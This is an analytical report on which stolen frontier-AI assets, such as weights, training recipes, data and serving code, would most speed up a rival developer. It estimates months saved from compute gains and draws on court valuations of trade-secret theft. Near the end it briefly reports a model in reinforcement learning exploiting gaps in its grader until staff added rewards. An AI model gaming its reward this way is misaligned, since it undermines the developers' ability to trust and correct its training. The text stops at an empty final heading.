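# Which stolen AI assets would most speed up a rival developer, and how to tell

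## What there is to steal and who would want it

A frontier model is an AI model at least as capable as the best models of its time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few other companies spend billions of dollars a year building such models and keep most of the details secret. Competitors who started later or have less money could use those details. In September 2026, US federal agencies alleged that Chinese AI firms were taking American companies' trade secrets on an industrial scale to save money and get to market faster (Egypt Independent, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, 2026).

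A company's trade secrets can range from a file of several terabytes to a single sentence that one engineer could tell another. The company cannot guard them all equally closely, so it needs a way to judge which would help a rival build better models, and how much sooner.

### How developers make and run a frontier model

The leading companies publish little about their methods, and the fullest accounts come from developers who release everything. In November 2026 a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released six models together with the data, code and logs behind them. Its technical report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the development of the largest model from start to finish. That model has about 379 billion weights, the numbers adjusted during training that determine what the model does.

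Work begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the ones before it, and after every batch a training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right tokens more probable. The K2-Horizon team ran this process over 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining uses most of the compute (the calculation that training requires), and a mistake at full scale is expensive, so the team settled the main choices beforehand with small experiments. It fitted a rule for how large each adjustment should be in models of different sizes, and it chose the mix of web text, code and mathematics by predicting how the finished model would score. The team then continued the same prediction task on a further 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, and extended the amount of text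 the model can handle at once to 512,000 tokens. Models nearer the frontier train on more tokens. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained the larger of its two 2026 models, which has 1.6 trillion weights, on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

Post-training turns the pretrained model into a useful assistant or agent. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to train a separate copy of the model for each of five domains, such as search and tool use. Each copy acts in a test environment, a checking program scores the outcome, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, looked for remaining weaknesses, and trained the merged model on worked demonstrations to fix them. The whole process took about 13 days of running time. DeepSeek trained its specialists in much the same way but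 combined them by distillation, training a single model to match their outputs. A rival choosing between merging and distillation would have to test both, or find out from someone who already had.

The last stage is inference, which means running the finished model. Every token costs money, so developers write serving software that spreads the model over many chips and stores intermediate results for reuse. The savings can be large. When handling a million tokens of text, DeepSeek's larger model needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor and 10% as much memory for intermediate results. Cheaper inference also helps with training, because in reinforcement learning a model has to produce many outputs to be scored.

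This account of the stages leaves out most of the spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much of three companies' research and development compute went into the final training runs of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, and 12.3% and 22.6% at the Chinese companies Z.ai and MiniMax over slightly later periods. The rest went to trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. This suggests that a competitor who learned what works could repeat the result for a fraction of the original cost, though Denain and Wu are cautious about this inference. Companies that copy the frontier should need fewer experiments and so spend a larger share on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction but Z.ai does not, and data from three companies with wide error margins can't settle whether it holds.

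### What each stage leaves behind

Developers treat the products of this work as separable. In *Apertus 1.5*, a report on a publicly funded Swiss model, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) distinguish weights, data, code, recipes and values (the written principles that guide a model's behaviour). They observe that even the strongest openly released models typically come as weights alone. A developer that releases its weights but withholds its recipe may think the recipe is worth more, or it may just want to avoid lawsuits over its data or the work of tidying its code.

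Helen Toner, who heads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gave a similar list in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026): the models themselves, algorithmic secrets, training datasets and hardware. The hardware entry mostly means chip designs, and she points out that a thief can do little with one unless a leading-edge factory will make the chips. The other entries can be divided further by stage.

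| Asset | Where it comes from | What a copy consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Every training stage, including saved intermediate versions | One large file or set of files: 758 GB for the largest *K2-Horizon* model, probably several terabytes for the leading closed models, by Toner's estimate |
| Code | Data preparation, training and evaluation | Software repositories, 17 of them for *K2-Horizon* |
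| Configurations | Choices made before and during training | Short files of settings, such as model dimensions and data proportions |
| Training data | Collection, filtering and synthesis | 21.6 TB of pretraining data for *K2-Horizon* |
| Experiment records | Trial runs and final runs | Logs, charts and notes on what worked and what failed |
| Serving software | Inference | Programs that schedule requests, manage memory and divide work among chips |
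| Staff experience | All of the above | No file at all, only people |

An asset's size is a poor guide to its value. Data and weights are the largest items in the table, but an algorithmic secret may fit into a sentence or two, and Toner notes that such secrets often travel in the heads of researchers who change employers.

### Algorithmic insights

Several rows of the table list knowledge of how to build a model well, which the American research institute RAND calls algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) defines them as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve an AI system's efficiency, performance, ease of deployment or similar qualities. The definition covers both the idea and its working implementation. The paper sorts insights into three categories by the point at which a developer applies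 them.

Pretraining and training-time insights improve a model before or during its main training. The best-known public example is the transformer, a model design in which each token draws directly on the others in the text, so chips can process a whole passage in parallel instead of word by word. Post-training insights improve the model afterwards, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the main model trains to score well on those predictions. Inference and deployment insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or better in use. For example, in speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them, which saves time whenever the draft is right.

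The definition of an insight leaves out model weights, raw datasets and compute, so it covers a method for cleaning data but not the cleaned data itself. It also leaves out public knowledge, such as backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how each weight should change), unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

That distinction is less clear in practice. Mercor, a startup that supplies training data to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026, as Nolan reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026). Meta suspended its work with the firm. According to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026), the industry worried that the breach might have exposed training methods as well as personal data. Weights can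 also reveal some of the innovations that went into them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge.

The three categories also overlap. RAND lists mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, under pretraining in one passage and under inference in another. DeepSeek's inference savings come largely from design choices made before pretraining. Despite the overlap, the categories are still useful for finding particular insights.

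### Theft that helps a rival build, and other theft

People steal AI assets for several reasons, and only some of those thefts help anyone build their next model sooner. Weights are the clearest example. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), someone who holds the weights needs only two more things to use the model without restriction: compute for inference, which the study put at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and the model's architecture, which the thief might infer from the weights. A fraudster or a hacking team could do serious damage this way without training anything.

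An intruder who sabotages a company by secretly altering its weights or training data may slow that company down and improve a rival's relative position, but this does not speed up the rival's own development. Resale is harder to classify because the seller builds nothing, so whether the theft advances AI development depends on the buyer.

These distinctions matter because the ranking of assets can change with the purpose. Toner calls weights the crown jewels and reports broad agreement that they deserve the highest priority. A thief who gets them has the model's capabilities without the team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that training took, and can modify the model or build on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues accept that weights give a thief capability that can be used immediately, but argue that certain insights are in some respects worth more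 than any single model, because a developer can apply them to successive generations of models. For example, someone who had obtained the core technique of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its publication would have had no model to run, but the technique would have improved every language model they trained afterwards. The two views can both be right if Toner is considering everything a thief might do with a model, while Brass-Gershovich and colleagues are considering what a rival can build.

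Past thefts have involved several kinds of asset. Toner describes an attacker who got into OpenAI's internal communication channels in 2023 and took information about how the company develops its technology. She also cites Linwei Ding, a Google employee convicted in January 2026 of taking confidential files, many about Google's AI chips. She does not estimate how far either theft advanced a competitor.

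### Four recipients

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress that the value of a stolen insight depends heavily on what its recipient already has. A training recipe is worth little to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out. Four kinds of recipient cover most cases.

A compute-rich competitor has money and chips on the scale of the leaders. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. A company of that size can afford to test almost any idea it hears about. It has probably found many of its rivals' methods on its own, so most of what it could steal would duplicate what it already has.

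The skilled developer short of chips, by contrast, would want anything that saves compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai) combined. American export controls make the shortage harder to fix. Skill is less of a problem, and *DeepSeek-V4* puts its own model's reasoning only about three to six months behind the best.

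A small developer can train models, but not ones close to the size of the largest. Project Apertus, run by Swiss universities and their national supercomputing centre, illustrates the scale, with models of 8 and 70 billion weights. A team this size could make little use of a recipe for pretraining a model with trillions of weights. It could use post-training and inference methods that need little compute, because it could apply them to models that others have already released.

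The fourth possible recipient is a criminal group that does not train models. The hacking group Lapsus$ claimed responsibility for the Mercor breach, according to the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). Toner puts the stolen data at four terabytes, much of it probably usable for training advanced models. Such a group would not train on the data itself, but it could sell the data to one of the other three recipients.

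### The question

By how much would this asset, in these hands, bring forward the date at which the recipient builds a given capability? To answer, one has to fix the asset, the recipient and the capability, which might be a certain score on a test or the ability to finish a week-long programming job unaided. The speed-up is then a difference between two dates:

$$\Delta = T_{\text{without}} - T_{\text{with}}$$

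Here $T_{\text{with}}$ is the date when the recipient builds a model with that capability if it has the stolen asset. $T_{\text{without}}$ is the date when it would have built one without the theft, through its own research and whatever it could learn from other sources. A recipient that runs stolen weights has the capability on the first day, but the theft counts as a speed-up only to the extent that it helps the recipient build its own models.

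The second date can change. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that a capability usually gets cheaper to copy after the first developer has shown it to be possible, because chips improve, methods need less compute and knowledge of how to do it spreads. This limits how much time some thefts can save. If DeepSeek would match today's best reasoning models in three to six months anyway, theft can't bring that forward by more than three to six months. The limit doesn't apply to capabilities that nobody has built yet. For those, stealing a method that improves several generations of models could save more time than stealing a copy of the current model.

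Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe how to protect an insight but deliberately leave it to others to estimate the effect of losing one. Researchers who quantify the benefit of a method usually express it as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to rise to give the same improvement. Converting that factor into months saved requires knowing how quickly the recipient could have obtained the extra compute.

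## How to measure the lead a stolen asset gives

If a rival steals a training recipe that makes its pretraining three times as efficient, an analyst could state the benefit as compute saved, time saved or cost avoided. These measures often give different results. A theft that saves one company half a year's spending may save another less than a week's, and a thief can avoid spending millions of dollars on research but still never finish a product.

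### Compute saved

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, wanted to compare improvements that show up on different tests. Five extra points on a mathematics exam may reflect more progress than five extra points on a reading test, or less. They converted both into training compute, which improves performance on almost everything, and called the result the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has four steps:

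1. Train a model without the new method, using compute $C$ as efficiently as possible, and record its score $p$.
2. Train a model with the method, using the same compute, and record its score $p^*$.
3. Estimate the compute $C'$ that a model without the method would need to reach $p^*$.
4. Divide. The gain is $C'/C$.

In one example from Davidson and colleagues, a model with 6 billion weights wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a copy trained to recognise correct solutions picked the best. This beat a model with 175 billion weights and no checker. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, and many of their figures are lower bounds like this one. With the checker, each answer took about 200 times as much compute to produce, which the gain excludes because it counts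 only training compute.

A single number would be enough if every method helped equally at every scale, but some of the most important ones don't. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, replace the number with a function of compute. If $A$ is the old method and $A'$ the new one, the gain $f(C)$ satisfies

$$\text{performance}\left(A',\ \frac{C}{f(C)}\right) = \text{performance}(A,\ C)$$

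If $f(C) = 3$, a run that needs $9 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP with the old method needs $3 \times 10^{24}$ with the new one.

This definition measures how much compute the new method would save in matching the old method's result. Davidson and colleagues instead estimate how much extra compute the old method would need to match the new method's result. The two answers agree only if the gain is the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained small transformers and small LSTMs (long short-term memory networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time) and fitted a curve to each. By those curves, a transformer would need about a seventh of the compute to match an LSTM trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP, but an LSTM would need about 15 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with $10^{16}$ FLOP. Both figures are correct, so a quoted gain is ambiguous unless the starting run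 is specified.

The gap between the two designs widens as compute grows, so a gain measured at a leading company's scale can be far too high for a smaller recipient. The size of that error is also hard to estimate. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate their curves across several orders of magnitude and put the combined gain by 2023 from all the methods they studied at 3,360. Changing the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction moves that estimate to 485 or 35,860, even with the curves held fixed at $10^{16}$ FLOP.

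The gain also depends on the method used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, whose gain grows by about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs but stays at a constant factor of 2 when compared with ordinary transformers. An estimate of what a thief would gain should therefore use the recipient's current method as the baseline. A developer that already trains mixture-of-experts models would learn nothing from the idea, even if it once helped the field a great deal.

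Multiplying the separate gains from a stolen collection of methods can overstate the collection's value. When Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the gains of individual changes between an LSTM and a modern transformer, they got 21.7, but making all the changes together gave a gain of 7.9.

### From compute to months

Effective compute can be used to convert an efficiency gain into time saved. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, defines it as training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. A developer that triples its efficiency can build a model that would otherwise have needed three times the compute. The time saved is how long that threefold increase would ordinarily have taken.

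Let $g$ be the factor by which the recipient's effective compute grows each year without the theft, and let $k$ be the gain from the stolen recipe, as Davidson and colleagues define it, at the recipient's own scale. After $t$ years of ordinary growth, effective compute is $g^t$ times larger. Setting $g^t = k$ and converting to months gives

$$\Delta = 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}$$

Estimates of $g$ combine growth in compute with improvement in methods. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. For methods, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, revised in February 2026, lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Multiplying 5 by 3 gives $g = 15$, so a recipe with a gain of 3 saves about 4.9 months. If the recipient is short of chips and its compute doubles each year, $g$ is 6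 and the same recipe saves about 7.4 months.

Other estimates of progress in methods are much higher. Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold. Companies behind the frontier may improve even faster because they can learn from the leaders. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts their rate at 16-fold to 60-fold a year.

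| Recipient | Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth from methods and data | $g$ | Months saved by a gain of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer on the recent trend | 5× | 3× | 15 | 4.9 |
| Frontier developer, using Epoch AI's best guess for methods | 5× | 10× | 50 | 3.4 |
| Developer whose compute grows only as fast as global sales of AI chips | 2.5× | 3× | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| Developer short of chips | 2× | 3× | 6 | 7.4 |
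| Developer short of chips, using MIRI's lower figure for catching up | 2× | 16× | 32 | 3.8 |

The estimates of time saved differ less than the growth rates because they depend on the logarithm of $g$. With compute still growing fivefold, the saving falls from 5.7 months to 2.4 across Epoch AI's interval for methods. The saving also depends on the logarithm of the gain, so a recipe with a gain of 9 saves only twice as much time as one with a gain of 3.

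A recipient that grows slowly saves more months from the same gain. The difference could be larger than the table suggests, because a company with fewer chips can also run fewer experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models methods as the result of compute spent on experiments, and concludes that halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of capability, measured by the length of task that AI can complete. If that held for a single company, halving the growth rate behind $g = 15$ would double the saving to 9.7 months. The paper calls its assumption about methods contestable, and that assumption fits poorly with a company that gets many of its ideas from others.

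However, training at a smaller scale can reduce the time saved. If the recipe's gain falls from 3 to 1.5 on the smaller runs that a developer with few chips can do, the recipe saves that developer 2.7 months at $g = 6$, less than it saves the frontier developer.

After a one-off gain, the recipient reaches each later milestone the same number of months early, until the point when it would have had the recipe anyway. Some assets, such as software that lets researchers run more experiments each week, might raise $g$ itself, and then the lead would keep growing. Raising $g$ from 6 to 7 would bring forward a milestone two years away by about two months, and one four years away by nearly four.

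All of this assumes that the recipient wouldn't have found the recipe on its own. Suppose it would have done so $D$ months later. On that day it would have had the recipe plus $D$ months of progress on everything else. The theft can't put the recipient in a better position today than it would have reached by then, so the saving can't exceed $D$. Combining this limit with the conversion gives, roughly,

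$$\Delta \leq \min\left(D,\ 12 \times \frac{\ln k}{\ln g}\right)$$

The recipient may save less than this limit allows. A model it plans to train a year from now would use the recipe even without the theft, so the theft helps that model only by freeing research effort in the meantime. A pretraining recipe also gives no benefit until the recipient starts its next large run.

### Cost avoided

The most familiar measure is the money an asset saves the rival. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, including about $500 million on the final training runs of released models. Knowing what works could save a rival more than the cost of those runs, because without that knowledge it might have to pay for much of the other $4.5 billion of work.

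These figures are rough. Epoch AI took total spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. It estimated the cost of the final runs separately. For the largest, GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Combining all the low values gives about $130 million for that run, and combining all the high values gives about $1.2 billion.

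For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu could use spending that the companies disclosed when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Over a year, MiniMax spent $141 million on research and development compute, including roughly $32 million on final runs, and Z.ai spent $216 million, including roughly $27 million on final runs. Much of MiniMax's $32 million was for Hailuo, its family of video models. Leaving out the Hailuo runs roughly halves the share of MiniMax's spending that went on final runs, to about 12%. This is a lower bound because Denain and Wu couldn't remove Hailuo's research costs from the total.

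Some of the exploration requires large experiments because small ones can mislead. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a method whose benefit grows with scale may look modest in a small trial, and that some methods might even hurt small models but help large ones. Finding such a method takes one or more large trials, and most large trials of new ideas may fail. A thief who knows that a particular method works at scale can skip that search.

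But a developer with a stolen recipe would probably still have to pay for some experiments. MiniMax and Z.ai, both Chinese companies, could draw on published research and on the behaviour of the leading models, which should have spared them some exploration. Even so, for every dollar spent on a final training run, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other research compute and Z.ai about $7.10, compared with $9.40 at OpenAI. This is weak evidence about theft, because public hints are vaguer than a stolen recipe and some of the money went on work that no recipe would replace.

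Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest why. When they reversed four improvements in a modern transformer one at a time, the separate effects implied a combined gain of 3.55. When they reversed all four at once, the gain was only 1.33. They compare this to a Model T engine, which might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. A stolen method could likewise help less in a model with a different architecture. Settings also matter. The same team found it nearly impossible to scale up a transformer with an older optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) when they used large batches of data, but another team had found that the right settings almost closed the gap with the newer optimiser. A recipient whose models, data or chips differ from the victim's would have to find its own settings.

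The cost avoided is therefore what the recipient would expect to spend developing the method itself, minus what it spends getting the stolen version to work. The time this saves depends on the recipient's budget. If a theft spared MiniMax $70 million of experiments, it would save about half a year of research compute at the spending rate MiniMax disclosed. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's reading of press reports, so the same theft would save it about six days. These figures don't predict the actual speed-up, because the recipient may only be able to spend the saved money on experiments that matter less.

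### How courts value stolen know-how

American judges have had to value this kind of benefit in money. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, the owner of a stolen secret can claim its own losses and the thief's unjust gains. Some owners have tried to count the research and development costs the thief avoided as part of those gains, and courts disagree about when they may do so (Smolowe, Cummings and colleagues, 2026, *The Debate Over Avoided Cost Damages in Trade Secret Misappropriation Cases*).

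In *Epic Systems v. Tata Consultancy Services*, an employee of the Indian technology company Tata had taken thousands of files from Epic, an American software company. Tata used them to compare Epic's product with its own and to fill gaps in its software. Epic valued this head start at what it would have cost to develop the information. Tata's expert replied that the figure should be 30 to 40% lower because Tata's overseas staff were cheaper. The court awarded $140 million on that basis under Wisconsin law, and an appeals court upheld the award in 2020. The appeals judges stressed that the award reflected what Tata had saved, which may differ from what Epic had spent. The same adjustment applies to AI, because a recipient that pays less for engineers but more for scarce chips would save a different amount from what its victim spent.

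A theft that never leads to a product can save the thief development costs, but it saves no time. A Chinese glass company obtained a confidential report on a new plastic for aircraft windows from a former employee of PPG Industries. It asked PPG's subcontractor to make the same moulds, and the subcontractor alerted PPG. The appeals court accepted that the company had made no commercial gain, but upheld the lower court's award of three times the roughly $8.8 million in development costs that the company had avoided.

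Judge Hamilton (2024), in *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd*, describes a theft that did lead to products. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had struggled to match Motorola's digital models. It hired three of Motorola's engineers, who brought source code and thousands of technical documents with them, and between 2010 and 2014 it launched radios that worked just like Motorola's. The trial court put three different prices on the theft:

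| What the court measured | Amount |
|---|---|
| Development costs that Hytera avoided | $73.6 million |
| Motorola's lost profits | $86.2 million |
| Hytera's profits from the secrets, May 2016 to June 2019 | $135.8 million |

The jury counted both Hytera's avoided research costs and its profits. The trial judge removed the avoided costs because Hytera's profits would have been smaller if it had paid for its own research, so the jury had counted part of the benefit twice. The appeals court upheld the remaining $135.8 million, plus $271.6 million in punitive damages. An analyst of AI theft can make the same mistake by adding the value of the months saved to the cost of the research the rival would have done in those months.

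The size of an award also depends on legal rules that have little to do with how much the theft helped the thief. In *Syntel v. TriZetto*, a jury awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the costs Syntel avoided. An appeals court threw out that award in 2023. It accepted that Syntel had benefited, but reasoned that TriZetto's secrets had kept their commercial value and that compensation for lost profits already covered the harm. After a second trial on damages, TriZetto received $70 million for lost profits, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?*. The award fell because the basis for compensation changed, even though Syntel's head start was the same in both trials.

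### Benefits the measures leave out

Training compute is a poor measure of the value of several useful kinds of know-how. Gundlach and colleagues mention FlashAttention, a way of organising calculations on a chip that saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, and methods that make a training run less likely to fail. These may not show up as large compute-equivalent gains, but they can help a developer finish a model sooner.

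A large gain can also mislead. When Davidson and colleagues applied a simple scaling rule to Minerva, a Google model trained on carefully cleaned scientific papers, the gain on one mathematics test was 1.2 million. They considered some of the rule's estimates implausible. A figure that high may mean only that extra compute barely raises the test score, so any improvement counts as a huge gain. A large gain may also be limited to one skill. Training a model to follow instructions gave a gain of more than 3,900 when people judged how well it followed them, but no gain on many standard language tests.

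The calculation can't be done when a method gives access to a new capability. Davidson and colleagues give the example of software that lets a language model run code, store memories and browse the web. No amount of extra training would enable a bare model to do those things, so there is no $C'$ to estimate. They suggest comparing one such agent with another instead. That would show how much better a stolen agent design is than the recipient's own, but it wouldn't help if the recipient had none. The function that Gundlach and colleagues use has the same problem if the old method stops improving at some level, because no finite amount of compute will take it past that level.

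For such a method, $k$ is unlimited, so the saving in months is limited only by $D$, the time the recipient would have needed to find it independently. Avoided cost is no easier to estimate, because it assumes that the recipient could have reached the same result with enough research. Hytera's case shows that this assumption can be doubtful. In an order in the same litigation, Judge Pacold (2025) wrote that the company still had no working prototype after years of effort. The $73.6 million is an estimate of what success would have cost Hytera, but nobody knows when, or whether, it would have succeeded.

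## Model weights

Stolen weights speed up work on a rival's own next model only if the rival uses them in development. A rival with enough chips and the software to serve the stolen model can use it to do research, train it further, train other models to imitate it, use it to write and grade training data, or study its design.

### Running the model as research labour

The best public evidence of how useful a model is as a researcher comes from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026), which measures how much coding agents help the company's own staff. A coding agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without human help, up from 23% in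 March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied with the kind of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing code for inference and serving.

This labour becomes more valuable as models improve, because fewer attempts fail, wasting less compute and leaving fewer failures for somebody to notice. If each attempt had an independent chance of success, the average number of attempts needed would have fallen from 4.3 in March to 2.2 in October for a two-to-four-hour task, and from 7.7 to 2.9 for the longer tasks. The same chips would finish two to three times as much work. The real improvement is probably smaller, because some tasks are beyond an agent however often it tries, and OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand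 over.

The rival's inference compute limits how much of this labour it can use. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median rate comes to $600,000 per person. MiniMax's research and development compute budget of $141 million would cover about 235 researchers at the median rate or about 25 at the 90th-percentile rate, with nothing left for training. A rival running stolen weights pays what the chips cost to run, which is less than the list price, but it needs the same chips for experiments and training.

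A rival with few chips would therefore get much less from stolen weights than the victim does. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's loose estimate that AI companies use their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders do.

OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's compute or 40% of its headcount. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) adds that 101 people took part and that the question was about three months of access. These answers would overstate the value of a theft, because almost any rival already has agents. It can run its own models or openly released ones, and may be able to rent the victim's model through a public interface. Stealing the model would help the rival only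 to the extent that the stolen copy is better than the best of these.

Stolen weights would speed up a rival most when the victim hasn't released the model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model that makes research much faster, but doubts that weights are worth much when open models are only a couple of months behind.

### Building on the copy

A rival can also use the stolen weights as the starting point for further training. It then skips pretraining, which normally starts from random numbers, and spends its compute on whatever it wants the model to do better. The saving can be large. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both from 2023.

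Nobody has published an account of building a model on stolen weights, but many developers have built on weights that others released. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on a small language model, distinguishes open-weight models, whose makers withhold the complete data or recipe, from open-recipe models, whose makers release what others need to reproduce the training. A company that builds on an open-weight model is in much the same position as a rival that has stolen only a weights file.

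The most informative case is Cursor, an American company that sells a code editor with a built-in AI agent. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a coding model built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K2.5 has about 1.04 trillion weights and uses 32 billion of them for each token. Cursor first compared possible starting models on its own tests of coding knowledge, and then did the following work:

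1. It continued pretraining on a large mix of data, mostly code. It used most of the compute for this stage on passages of 32,000 tokens, extended the length to 256,000 and finished with a short round of worked coding tasks.
2. It trained the model by reinforcement learning on a large set of coding problems, in test environments that imitate real sessions in its editor.
3. It wrote a new benchmark from its engineers' own sessions, because scores on public benchmarks often said little about how useful a model was in practice. The median task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 lines in two widely used public tests.

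The extra pretraining mattered even though Kimi K2.5 already contained a lot of knowledge about code. Cursor tested this on a smaller open model, Qwen3-Coder, by continuing its pretraining with three different amounts of compute and then giving each version the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra pretraining also got higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

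Composer 2 scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench, a test of work done through typed commands. Cursor considers that score comparable to those of the best systems. In May 2026 the company released Composer 2.5, built from the same Kimi weights. It ranked third on an index of coding agents, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*. Cursor had come close to the leaders in one valuable skill, coding, without a frontier pretraining run of its own.

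But the newsletter handyai (2026) reports in *Model Drop* that 85% of Composer 2.5's total compute went into Cursor's own post-training and reinforcement learning. If that total includes Moonshot's original training, the free weights account for at most 15% of it. Without them, Cursor would have needed up to 1.18 times as much compute, which is about three weeks of growth at the frontier rate of 15-fold a year. This estimate leaves out the research Moonshot did before its final run, which may have cost several times as much as the run itself, and the months a company new to pretraining would have needed to learn it.

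Moonshot said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that Cursor used Kimi K2.5 through another company's hosting and training platform, under an authorised commercial partnership. A rival with stolen weights would instead have to set up its own systems or find a host that doesn't check where the weights came from.

Further training can also make a model worse. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to teach Wolof, a West African language, to an open model with 7 billion weights. The team compared the original with two adapted versions, on a scale from 0 to 1:

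| Version | Average over all tests | Understanding Wolof | Understanding English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned on worked examples | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Continued pretraining on Wolof text, then fine-tuned | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.37 |

The version with the most training scored lower on average than the model the team started from. The experiment is small, and the cause may have been a shortage of good Wolof text. A rival could have the same problem with stolen weights if it lacked suitable data or didn't know how to mix new material with old.

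### The copy as teacher and examiner

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of another, works better for someone who has the weights. A language model doesn't choose a word directly. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, which may contain more than 100,000 of them, and the serving program picks one. A customer usually sees just the text, or at best a few of the probabilities. The holder of the weights can record the full list at every position and train a student model to match it, by making this sum as small as possible:

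$$\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

Here $p_T(v)$ and $p_S(v)$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token $v$. The sum is zero when the two lists are identical. Suppose the teacher gives "large" a probability of 50%, "big" 30% and "huge" 15%. A student trained only on the finished text might learn that the next word was "large". Training on the list also teaches it that "big" and "huge" were plausible, so it learns more from each token.

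Cursor used this technique within its own model. To make Composer 2 faster, it added layers that draft several tokens ahead and trained them to match the main model's exact output probabilities so they would learn more quickly.

But a good teacher takes a lot of compute to run. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running a model takes two. A teacher as large as its student therefore adds about a third to the compute needed for training, and a teacher ten times as large adds more than three times the student's own training compute. The two models also need the same vocabulary for their lists to line up, so a rival may have to adopt the victim's vocabulary or settle for a less exact match. A student that only imitates will approach its teacher's ability, but it needs other training to go much further.

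A rival can also use the stolen model to produce training data. The model can write worked solutions at any volume, including the intermediate reasoning that many companies hide from customers, and no provider can cut off access. It can also grade other models' answers. The small mathematics model that Davidson and colleagues describe relied on a trained checker, and a rival could turn stolen weights into one. Such a checker would be most useful where a program can't test the answer.

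A rival with a strong grader would still need people to supervise the grading, because a model in reinforcement learning will exploit gaps in whatever it is scored on. Cursor rewarded Composer 2 for coding style and communication as well as for correct code. During training, the model sometimes began to leave long reasoning in code comments or stopped using any tool except the command line, and Cursor's staff had to add further rewards to correct it.

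### Reading the design from the file

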